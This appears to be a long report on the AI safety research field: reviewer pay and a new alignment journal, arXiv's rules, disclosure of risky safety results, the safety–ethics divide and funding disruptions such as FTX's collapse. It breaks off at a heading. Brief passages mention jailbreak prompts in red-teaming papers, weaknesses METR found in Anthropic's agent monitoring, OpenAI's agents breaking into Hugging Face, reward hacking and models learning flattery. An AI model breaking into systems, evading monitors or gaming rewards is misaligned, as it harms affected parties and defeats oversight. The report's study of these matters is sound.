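At $3,000 per paper, reviewing the 999 safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026 would cost about $3 million. Rejected papers need reviewing too. At ICLR's acceptance rate of 27.4 per cent, 999 acceptances imply about 3,650 submissions, which would cost about $11 million to review. That is about 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Finding the reviewers would be harder than finding the money. At three reviews per paper, the submissions would need about 11,000 reviews, or 18 from each of the 600 technical researchers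 on McAleese's list.

The ODYSSEY trial was cheaper but provides little evidence about whether paying reviewers works. Organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract, which came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow, so reviewers may have responded to the conference deadline more than to the money. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought.

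The Company of Biologists, a publisher, used to pay reviewers $25 but stopped at their request because the money wasn't worth the paperwork, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Credit for Peer Review* (2018). A payment of $600 is more likely to be worth it, but it could also make reviewing feel like a job to people who used to do it as a duty. Some good reviewers can't accept payment at all, including most government researchers and foreign students on education visas. The founders would let them direct the money to a charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

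### Objections to a separate journal

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. Reviewers get double pay if an editor judges their review excellent, and editors may favour friends. Several editors and advisers work for AI companies or safety organisations whose staff are likely to submit papers. The journal's first-year money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with some from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a few donors support both the research and the venue that judges it. The founders say that the editorial board makes the scholarly decisions, and that an adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints about editors. They also say they will scrap the payments to reviewers if the payments do more harm than good. But their draft policies left the conflict-of-interest rules for later, and those rules will need to be strict.

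Another objection is that a separate journal could isolate alignment from mainstream machine learning. Silva already describes the safety community as insular. The founders say they chose a journal over a conference partly to bring in reviewers from neighbouring fields, whereas conferences draw reviewers from the people who submit. But an author who publishes in the journal can't publish the same work at ICML, where far more machine-learning researchers would see it. Authors can instead publish at a conference first, then submit a substantially extended version to the journal.

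A new journal also has no prestige, which matters most to people looking for academic jobs. The founders admit that some authors will hesitate, but hope that well-known editors, fast decisions, permanent identifiers for each paper and awards for the best work will help persuade them. A senior researcher with a secure post can take the risk, but a doctoral student with one good paper would usually do better to try a leading conference first.

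### arXiv's new limits

The Alignment Journal requires a preprint on arXiv or a similar server before it will consider a paper. Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has refused review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review, as arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). Authors must supply proof, according to The Decoder. 404 Media reported that arXiv complained that many of the AI-assisted reviews it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

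The rule affects safety research because people often set out a new risk or research agenda before there is anything to test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which influenced the field largely by choosing good problems, might be hard to post under it. Authors can still post such work on the Alignment Forum, and the journal makes exceptions for papers that the preprint servers won't take. The Stanford Digital Repository offers a permanent identifier for affected papers, but only to Stanford authors, so independent researchers have fewer options.

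In May 2026 arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly haven't checked what an AI system wrote for them. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples such as invented references and leftover notes from the model. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The ban will mostly catch careless people, and well-disguised but worthless papers will still get through. Since February 2026 authors have also had to supply an English version of their papers. This requirement drew record complaints from researchers, according to Physics Today (2026). Authors can translate their papers for free with software, but a bad translation can misstate a technical result.

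### When publishing a safety result could do harm

Publishing some safety results can help people misuse AI or make safety tests less reliable. A red-teaming paper may contain prompts that get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot that millions of people use. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to a criminal. Publishing the questions in a safety test can ruin the test, because developers may train on them without noticing.

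Authors therefore need to estimate how much the details would help an attacker who couldn't easily find them elsewhere, and how much defenders need them.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | The details add little to what attackers know, or many defenders need them | Nobody can take the details back |
| Publish the finding but not the working prompts, data or model | The lesson is useful without them | Most outsiders can't repeat the experiment |
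| Wait before publishing | Someone can fix the weakness by a known date | Users face a risk they don't know about |

Delaying publication works best for a weakness in one company's product, such as those METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, because the company can repair it. Delay is much less useful for a model with downloadable weights, since the developer can't update copies people already have. Attackers may also find the weakness during the delay. If they have a 10 per cent chance of doing so each month, the chance is 27 per cent over three months and 72 per cent over a year. Authors who delay should therefore set a date when they will publish even if the company hasn't finished the repair. Without a deadline, a company could also use safety as an excuse to keep an embarrassing result secret.

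Researchers also disagree about what is dangerous. A paper on training more capable agents may seem harmless to someone who worries mainly about terrorism but very harmful to someone who fears losing control of AI. In the title of a 2023 post included in LessWrong's list *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, Thane Ruthenis urges people not to share information that would be dangerous according to other people's models of AI risk. Following that advice strictly would give the most worried person in the field a veto over everyone's papers. But researchers who consult only people who share their views may miss a real danger, so it makes sense to ask at least one informed person who disagrees with them.

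Researchers who are unsure whether to publish a result need to ask before they submit. The Alignment Journal requires a public preprint and lists papers under review on its homepage, so a result is already public before its reviewers could advise keeping it secret. Some publishers do check for misuse risk. Springer Nature used automated software to screen nearly half a million manuscripts for it, among other things, in 2025, but many authors will already have posted a preprint by the time of such a check. An author who withholds code or data can still submit to the Alignment Journal, but its editors count poor reproducibility against a paper and want the reviewer's abstract to state what is missing.

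## Collaboration between computer science and ethics

Deciding whether to publish a dangerous result takes technical knowledge and a judgement about which risks are acceptable. So does training a chatbot on what people prefer. Computer scientists are better prepared for the technical part and ethicists for the judgement. But safety and ethics researchers often work apart, and some think the other group studies the wrong problems.

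### Whose preferences should a model learn?

In RLHF, the developer gives each answer a score r that fits human raters' choices between pairs of answers, usually with the formula

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose a user asks about assisted dying. Sixty of 100 raters want the chatbot to set out the arguments (A), and 40 want it to suggest talking to a doctor (B). The difference between the scores is then ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Next, the developer trains the chatbot to score well without changing its behaviour too much. A setting called β determines how heavily such changes count against it. If the chatbot used to give both answers equally often, then in theory its new odds are

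odds of A against B = (60/40)^(1/β)

The chatbot gives answer A 60 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 98 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. An engineer might choose the lower value because it improves average scores, without noticing that the chatbot now rarely gives the answer 40 per cent of raters wanted. The choice of raters matters just as much, because if the company had recruited them in a country where 60 per cent prefer B, the chatbot would nearly always give B at the lower value.

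The formula can't determine which result is better. If raters disagree about a fact, the developer should follow the evidence. If they disagree about style, the chatbot could ask the user. On assisted dying, one could argue for giving extra weight to terminally ill people, or for protecting vulnerable users even if most raters object.

| Decision | Technical part | Ethical part |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates the answers? | How many raters give a stable result | Whose views should count, and for how much |
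| How should their ratings be combined? | Predicting where raters will disagree | Whether to follow the majority or offer several answers |
| Which preferences should the model ignore? | Detecting them reliably | Deciding which are harmful or unfair |
| Did the training work? | Testing on new questions and looking for reward hacking | Deciding which failures matter most |

Developers who ignore ethics can harm people they never thought about. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites an earlier finding that methods for reducing toxic language biased models' predictions against marginalised groups. Ethicists may also make demands that never affect the model if they ignore the technical side. For example, an ethics board could demand equal respect for every culture, but if raters rewarded flattery during training, the model will still flatter users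 from all of them.

### Who writes papers together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

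Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of keywords. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 were classed as safety papers, the 2,959 that scored 0 as ethics papers, and the 609 in between as mixed. The 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers were scored in the same way across all their papers. Of these, 1,233 were safety authors, 1,003 were ethics authors and 2,328, or 51 per cent, were mixed.

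The main result is a homophily of 83.1 per cent, meaning that 83.1 per cent of collaborations join people of the same group. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their definitions rule that out. A joint paper counts towards both authors' scores, so if a safety author and an ethics author write one together, at least one of them becomes mixed. The two exclusive groups could therefore never collaborate with each other, and homophily among their members would be 100 per cent.

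Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations stay within safety and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' stay within ethics. For every 100 collaborations between the two fields, that implies 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591, or 83.1 per cent, stay within one field. The numbers fit exactly if there were only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller probably put each mixed author in the nearer group, though they don't explain this.

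If so, about five in six collaborations were between people who leaned the same way, compared with roughly half if two groups of similar size paired up at random. The difference is real, but the method exaggerates it, because sharing a paper makes two authors' scores more alike, especially when each has written only two papers. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which doesn't correct for this.

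They also counted the steps between authors, with one step linking two people who had written a paper together. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were linked, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety authors and 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to link to safety researchers than to each other. Within seven steps, the gap between safety–ethics pairs and the average for same-field pairs could have been due to chance.

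Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people is weaker. They traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and measured how many ran through the best-connected people.

| Share of safety–ethics paths | Real network | Labels shuffled | Collaborations rearranged at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
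| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 50 leading authors | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |

Most of the concentration remains even when the labels carry no information. A few prolific authors connect almost everyone in this network, including people in the same field. Losing them would hurt the network, but the table gives little reason to think it would especially hurt collaboration between safety and ethics.

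The large mixed group doesn't prove that the fields are close, either. The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a fairness researcher could be classed as mixed for using ordinary technical words.

### Do the two fields discuss each other's work?

Researchers can learn a lot from people they never write papers with, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how papers in each field discuss the other. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025 and had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model put 95.4 per cent of the papers in a category they call disengagement. Of the rest, 72 mostly set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own, and 32 attacked it. Three-quarters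 of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

A low score shows only that a paper didn't discuss the other field, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. Someone who writes about noisy training data may have no reason to discuss the other field. The scores are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's initial agreement with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own answers, so the higher figures aren't an independent check on the model's scores.

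The joint work in the 59 papers often concerned subjects where someone has to decide whose preferences count. About 31 per cent of the papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25 per cent with reward models, compared with 10 per cent each among the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with adversarial robustness, compared with 20 per cent of the disengaged papers.

Lack of time and money explains some of the separation. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines. Respondents ranked lack of time as the main obstacle to studying human participants, followed by lack of money. One interviewee gave up a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Most participants were recruited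 through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which is meant to bring the fields together, so other technical researchers may collaborate even less.

A better measure of joint work would look at decisions that require knowledge of both computer science and ethics. For example, someone could take a sample of papers on preference training and count how many justify their choice of raters and also test what the model learnt from those raters. This would exclude papers that did not need collaboration, but include a paper written by one person who knew both fields well.

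### Do extreme risks take resources from present harms?

Some ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, object to the attention that safety researchers give to human extinction. They argue that extinction from AI is speculative, while biased or intrusive systems already hurt people, especially those with little power. Because money, talent and public attention are limited, they say, work on extinction takes resources away from addressing existing harms and delays justice for the people affected.

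One reply to critics of AI safety's largest donors is that most safety research isn't about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an everyday problem for existing systems. They argue that treating safety as a project to prevent extinction excludes people who work on it for other reasons, misleads the public and makes sceptics resist useful precautions. But they searched for words beginning with "robust", which was bound to find many papers on noisy data, and they left out the forums where people discuss extinction most. The review shows that a broad safety field exists, but not that the critics are wrong about what its largest donors want.

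Another reply is that money spent on AI safety wouldn't otherwise go to ethics. A donor who fears a catastrophe from AI might switch to preventing pandemics rather than pay for fairness audits. This is plausible for philanthropy but less so for lawmakers' time or places on doctoral programmes, where one subject can more easily displace another. Roytburg and Miller found about as many ethics papers as safety papers, so safety hasn't driven ethics out of the conferences they studied, but their count doesn't measure how much more ethics research there might have been without the safety work. Funders' records could help by showing whether those who took up safety then cut their grants for ethics.

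The two sides also disagree about how likely extreme harm is. Some critics argued in 2022 that fears of losing control of AI assumed abilities that real systems often lacked. That argument has weakened since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the break-in was far from a threat to human survival. Even someone who considers extinction unlikely might want some research on it, because nobody could undo it.

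### Are ethics recommendations too vague?

Safety researchers and engineers, for their part, complain that an engineer who is told a system should be just or inclusive still doesn't know what to change in the training data or the code. If nobody can tell whether a developer has followed a recommendation, the developer can easily claim to have followed it.

Ethics researchers can answer that much of their work is specific. *Gender Shades* reported error rates by skin colour and sex, which a company could try to reduce. Other researchers have developed model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Some recommendations are meant for managers or lawmakers. For example, a right to appeal against an automated decision requires staff to hear the appeals, and no change to the model can replace those staff. The scholars can also point out that "aligned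 with human values" is as vague as "just", and that safety researchers have spent years turning it into something they can train models to do and test.

The complaint still has some support. Of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as engaging with or drawing on the other field, 42 to 50 per cent mention discrimination as a risk, but only 18 to 25 per cent offer methods for making systems fairer. Among papers that do neither, the figures are 35 and 30 per cent. The differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that people who write about both fields are more likely to raise the problem and less likely to offer a solution.

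### When separate specialisms are useful

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more joint work, but they also give good reasons for keeping some research separate. Independent groups can pursue different ideas without agreeing on a compromise. They can make progress on a technical problem without first settling a political argument, and a dispute over one subject is less likely to cost the other its funding. However, separate groups may reinvent each other's methods or miss problems that fall between the fields.

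Groups can work separately when one group's solution doesn't affect the other's. For example, researchers can make a model less sensitive to noisy images without consulting a philosopher. Separation causes problems when two goals conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Two teams working separately on these goals could both succeed and discover only at the end that a product can't easily use both solutions.

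### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement had 169 words, and about 10 per cent of papers in effect opted out, rising to 25 per cent among theory papers. Authors used words for good effects more often than words for bad ones. Some statements were thoughtful, and OpenAI's statement for GPT-3 ran to more than 4,000 words. The study did not measure whether writing a statement changed the authors' research.

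In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, which it used to ask researchers who had hired online workers how much they paid them. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) reports that disclosure of pay in such papers rose from 12 per cent (4 of 34) to 54 per cent (26 of 48) in a year. It stayed at 13 per cent at ICLR, which had a general code of ethics but fewer specific demands. The samples are small, but the comparison is good evidence that asking a specific question increases disclosure. It doesn't show that anyone paid the workers more. NeurIPS also used the checklist to ask about approval by an ethics board, but disclosure of that rose only from 18 to 19 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in psychology papers.

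The broader question about society is easier to dismiss. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" in its checklist and explains that the paper mentions only benefits. That may be reasonable for a statistical method, but an author with a more dangerous method can give the same answer. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist as long, tedious and unlikely to reach readers.

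### Does ethics review change the research?

NeurIPS reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics experts. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the experts received 13 papers with strong technical reviews in 2020. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

Technical reviewers do not flag ethical problems very accurately. NeurIPS (2022) reported that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in its main track had no apparent ethical problem. The organisers also searched for terms such as "facial recognition" and found papers with clear problems that no technical reviewer had flagged. The share of submissions flagged fell from 4.37 per cent in 2022 to 3.77 per cent in 2023, according to NeurIPS (2023). This may be because authors became more careful or because reviewers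 became less attentive.

Outsiders can't easily follow these cases at NeurIPS because it doesn't publicly label flagged papers and lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper, as its ethics chairs Chen and Hyland (2025) explain. ICLR, however, publishes its reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used them to find 1,857 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared it with the original submission.

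| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The next conference's reviewers might never learn of the concern. The 17 per cent figure could underestimate the effect of flags, because some authors whose papers were among the 1,411 untraced may have abandoned their projects after being flagged. It could also overestimate the effect, because some of the 76 groups might have made the same changes anyway, and the study did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones. If ICLR's flags are mistaken as often as those at NeurIPS, some authors who changed nothing were probably right not to.

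Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reassess the paper. They also want a first review before authors collect their data. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) similarly argues for a review board that acts at the start of a project. Early review seems more promising than a longer checklist, because changing a plan is much easier than repeating an experiment.

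### AIES, FAccT and IASEAI

FAccT and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, have given ethics researchers their own peer-reviewed venues since 2018. They have published many papers, but few combine ethics with safety. Of the 59 papers that did so in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample, 21 came from these two conferences and 38 from safety research. The conferences never required papers to join the two fields, so this isn't necessarily a failure. They may well have encouraged computer scientists and philosophers to write ethics papers together, but the count doesn't measure that.

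IASEAI was set up to cover both AI safety and AI ethics. Its annual conference brings researchers from the two fields together, but Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They suggest joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. One of the researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed said that attempts to bridge the two fields "didn't quite work this year", and another said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Two opinions are weak evidence, and neither study measured whether people who met at IASEAI went on to work together. The organisers could find out by comparing participants' co-authors and citations before and after they attended.

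### Joint posts and grants

Joint posts give one person time and standing in both fields. Kasirzadeh, for example, is affiliated with Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department, its department of software and societal systems, and Google DeepMind. Schmidt Sciences paid for part of her work on the divide. Such posts can produce joint research, but the people who get them might have worked across the divide anyway.

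Grants could remove the obstacles of time and money that Bo and colleagues found. A policy manager they interviewed funds student fellowships at universities, which have the ethics boards that the manager's nonprofit lacks. Another interviewee, who reviews grant applications, saw funders becoming more open to research on people and society. Neither gave figures. A funder could test its joint grants by comparing teams that narrowly won with teams that narrowly lost. After three years, it could check which teams were still working together and whether any developer had used their results.

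## How to estimate the harm from a disruption

When a funder collapses or a government ends a programme, the amount of money lost is a poor guide to the harm done to research, though people usually judge the damage by it. Losing $50 million may do a field little harm if other donors step in within weeks, while losing a $300,000 grant could end the only project on its subject.

### A method in five steps

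1. Work out what disappears, such as pay, computing power, access to models or the right to submit papers. Count only what people would really have received.
2. Estimate how long they will go without it.
3. Estimate how much others will replace, both during the gap and afterwards.
4. Estimate how many people will leave for good, because later money can't bring them back.
5. List the research that will stop and that nobody else does.

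Everything except the list can go into one formula. Suppose N researchers lose their funding and new money arrives after g years. Emergency support keeps a share e of them working in the meantime. Other funders then pay for a share r of the posts, but a share q of the people who held those posts have left for good, and training each successor costs c researcher-years. Over H years,

researcher-years lost = N × g × (1 − e) + N × (1 − r) × (H − g) + N × r × q × c

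The three terms are the work lost during the gap, the work lost in posts that are never funded again, and the effort needed to train newcomers for the other posts.

In this example, 400 independent safety researchers each cost $250,000 a year, or $100 million in total. A funder that pays for half of them collapses. A newcomer takes two years to become fully productive and does half as much work until then, so c is 1. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

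| | Quick replacement | Slow replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before new money arrives | 6 months | 2 years |
| Researchers kept working during the gap | 50% | 25% |
| Posts funded again afterwards | 90% | 60% |
| People from those posts who have left for good | 10% | 50% |
| Researcher-years missed during the gap | 50 | 300 |
| Researcher-years missed in posts never funded again | 90 | 240 |
| Researcher-years spent training newcomers | 18 | 60 |
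| Total lost over five years | 158 | 600 |
| Share of the field's 2,000 researcher-years | 8% | 30% |

The same collapse does almost four times as much damage when replacement is slow. Most of the difference comes from the delay and the departures it causes. Even if other funders eventually paid for 90 per cent of the posts in the slow case too, the field would still lose 450 researcher-years.

Emergency money is therefore good value, because it buys research at the usual price and also keeps people who would otherwise leave. But the formula treats all research as equally useful, and losing a funder's weakest projects may do little harm. It also counts a researcher who moves to an AI company's safety team as lost, although they are lost only to independent research and still work on safety.

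The list of research that stops should be considered separately, because an average may not show that a whole subject has ended. If ten of the 200 researchers work on jailbreaks, many others will continue that work. But if ten are the only people working on a particular theory, work on it stops, even though the total changes by the same amount. Subjects with very few papers in the conference count, such as AI control, deserve a closer look. The count doesn't show which other groups have the people and model access to continue the work, so someone has to find out.

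### What studies of other sciences suggest

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI safety, so the best estimates come from other fields. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax and census records to study staff at laboratories that depended on a single large grant from the US National Institutes of Health. It compared staff whose grant was renewed on time with those whose renewal came more than 30 days late. The delay raised the chance that a person no longer worked in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40 per cent increase. About half of those people seemed to have left the country permanently, and they became far less likely to publish. Staff who stayed in American jobs earned about 20 per cent less than colleagues with uninterrupted funding.

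For the 200 researchers in the example, 3 percentage points is only six people. The example assumes more departures because its gap is much longer and the original funder never comes back. Universities can also often cover a month or two of pay, while a small nonprofit may not be able to. Machine-learning researchers can usually find a well-paid job within weeks, so more of them might leave the field even if few end up unemployed.

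Losing people seems to do more lasting damage than losing equipment. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger compared German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of losing 10 per cent of its facilities. The bombed departments recovered, but the loss of scientists still reduced output decades later. The difference may be larger for safety research on downloadable models, since a group with money can rent processors the same day. It may be smaller for research that needs a company's unreleased model, because money can't replace that access.

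Replacement money can also change the research. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, linked grant records from 22 American universities to patents, publications and careers, and followed researchers before and after large, temporary cuts to federal funding in their narrow fields. Affected researchers published less and were less likely to found high-tech companies, but they patented more. They also turned to private funders, who are more likely to want to own the results. If an AI safety group replaced a public grant with a contract from an AI company, it might keep all its staff but lose the freedom to publish, and the formula would show no loss.

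### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth $20 million. By August the AI total was about $32 million.

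The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many grants it had promised, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Extrapolating from the fund's early spending would greatly overstate the loss. The fund gave $32 million to AI projects in five months, a rate of about $77 million a year. That would support about 300 researchers at $250,000 each, as many technical researchers as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2022. But those early months included a large open call for applications, and one $5 million investment went to Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. A better estimate would use a list of researchers who depended on the fund for their pay, but nobody has published one.

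The loss also affected grants the fund had already paid, because creditors could try to recover the money. Some recipients considered setting it aside, and researchers who do that have to stop work while the money is still in their account. Open Philanthropy invited recipients to apply for help, along with people who had never received what FTX promised them, but it didn't guarantee any.

In the short run, most applicants who had lost their funder could not replace it with Open Philanthropy, the largest one remaining. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* said that Open Philanthropy's available capital had already fallen with the stock market and that it would now have to choose among many more applicants. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and related causes for what it hoped would be about a month, though it honoured existing promises and still considered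 urgent requests. The pause lasted nearly three months, until late January 2023. Longterm Wiki reports that Open Philanthropy also set a new standard for grants when it ended the pause.

Small grants would have been cheap to replace. Of the Future Fund's first 262 grants across all causes, 119 (45 per cent) were for less than $50,000. Together they came to $2 million, or 1.5 per cent of the money. A new donor could have covered them all, although someone would have had to process 119 cases. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, enough to support about 25 people at $30,000 each, and made separate grants to organisations.

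Some readers of Open Philanthropy's statement argued that Open Philanthropy shouldn't save every project. One suggested three-month exit grants for weaker projects, so that people could find other work without hardship. Another suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff, who had already assessed the grants, which ones they had most confidence in. Both ideas would have shortened the funding gap without committing Open Philanthropy to another funder's choices.

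Safety papers at the large machine-learning conferences and McAleese's count of technical researchers still rose quickly over the next few years. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and the resulting interest in AI drew people and money into safety. The field might have grown faster if the Future Fund had survived. Total output is therefore a poor measure of the harm, which fell mainly on people with small grants and plans that depended on FTX.

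### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund had a much gentler transition in 2026. While looking for new leadership, its parent organisation, EA Funds, admitted that applicants to its funds had sometimes waited too long for decisions. In August, EA Funds closed the fund and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives the launch date as 11 August.

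In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund gave several reasons for closing it. The part-time managers had other work they considered more valuable, other funders now made similar grants, and some of the most promising grants, such as those to individuals or companies, created legal work and risk for the parent charity. He also thought the fund's reputation belonged to the people who had run it, and that a new team should earn its own.

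About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million will help start the new fund. The total is $3.7 million, while the old fund gave about $6 million in a typical year. If the new fund raised nothing else and no other donor helped, the first-year shortfall would be about $2.3 million. The old fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, so the shortfall would equal about 54 grants.

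The actual loss will probably be smaller. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, and the old fund forwarded applications to it when applicants had agreed. Former managers are also helping to choose the grants. But applicants with small, unusual projects now compete with much larger organisations and may get none of the money.

The Transformative AI Fund plans to hire a second full-time grantmaker. EA Funds expects most grants to be under $150,000 and wants to accept applications year-round. It warned that replies would be slower in the first few months and promised a report on its performance before the end of the year. That report should be a better guide to the harm than the old fund's balance. If median decision times and the number of grants to individuals have returned to their old levels, the disruption will have been short.

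A new fund that replaces an old fund's money doesn't immediately have its reputation. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to donors, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't apply its favourable evaluation of the old fund to a new team with a different remit. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so Giving What We Can lost two recommended funds in the same area at once.

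### When a team or institute changes its purpose

The breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team caused a different kind of loss, because its members kept their skills and could easily find other jobs. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years, for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

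Within weeks Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar work, and in June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Few of these people therefore count in the formula as having left the field for good. But they couldn't take OpenAI's processors or unreleased models with them, so the harm was greatest for research on how OpenAI's own training might fail, which Leike could no longer do from Anthropic. The loss of computing power depends on how much the team would have received, not on the promised 20 per cent.

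The American government kept its AI Safety Institute but changed its purpose. The director left in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's new tasks included testing models for risks involving cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, assessing foreign AI systems, and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

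Testing continued. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found serious security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. But some subjects lost official support. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the institute's research partners had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness. A count of staff or evaluations would not show this change. A better check is to list the subjects the institute worked on before and after June 2025, then find out whether anyone with comparable access took over the ones it dropped.

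### Cuts to public science

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for a large part of basic computer science at American universities. In spring 2025 it cancelled more than 1,500 grants, though courts later restored some of them. The White House also proposed to cut the NSF's budget by 57 per cent, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress refused, and in January 2026 gave the NSF about $8.75 billion for the year.

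A cancelled grant is an immediate loss, while a proposed cut should count only in proportion to its likelihood. If there had been a 20 per cent chance that Congress would accept the proposal, the expected cut would have been about 11 per cent. But the proposal could do harm even before Congress decided on the budget, because universities had to choose how many doctoral students to admit before then. A department can't go back in 2026 and fill a place it didn't offer in spring 2025.

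NSF offered only 1,000 graduate research fellowships in April 2025, half the usual number, and added 500 later. Few of the students who missed out would have worked on AI safety. The direct loss for safety research was probably small, since NSF's dedicated safety programme was worth only $20 million over two years. The indirect loss will take longer to appear. A student who didn't start a computer science doctorate in 2025 would have finished around 2030 and might have supervised others some years later, in a field that already has too few supervisors.

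### Visas and other border rules

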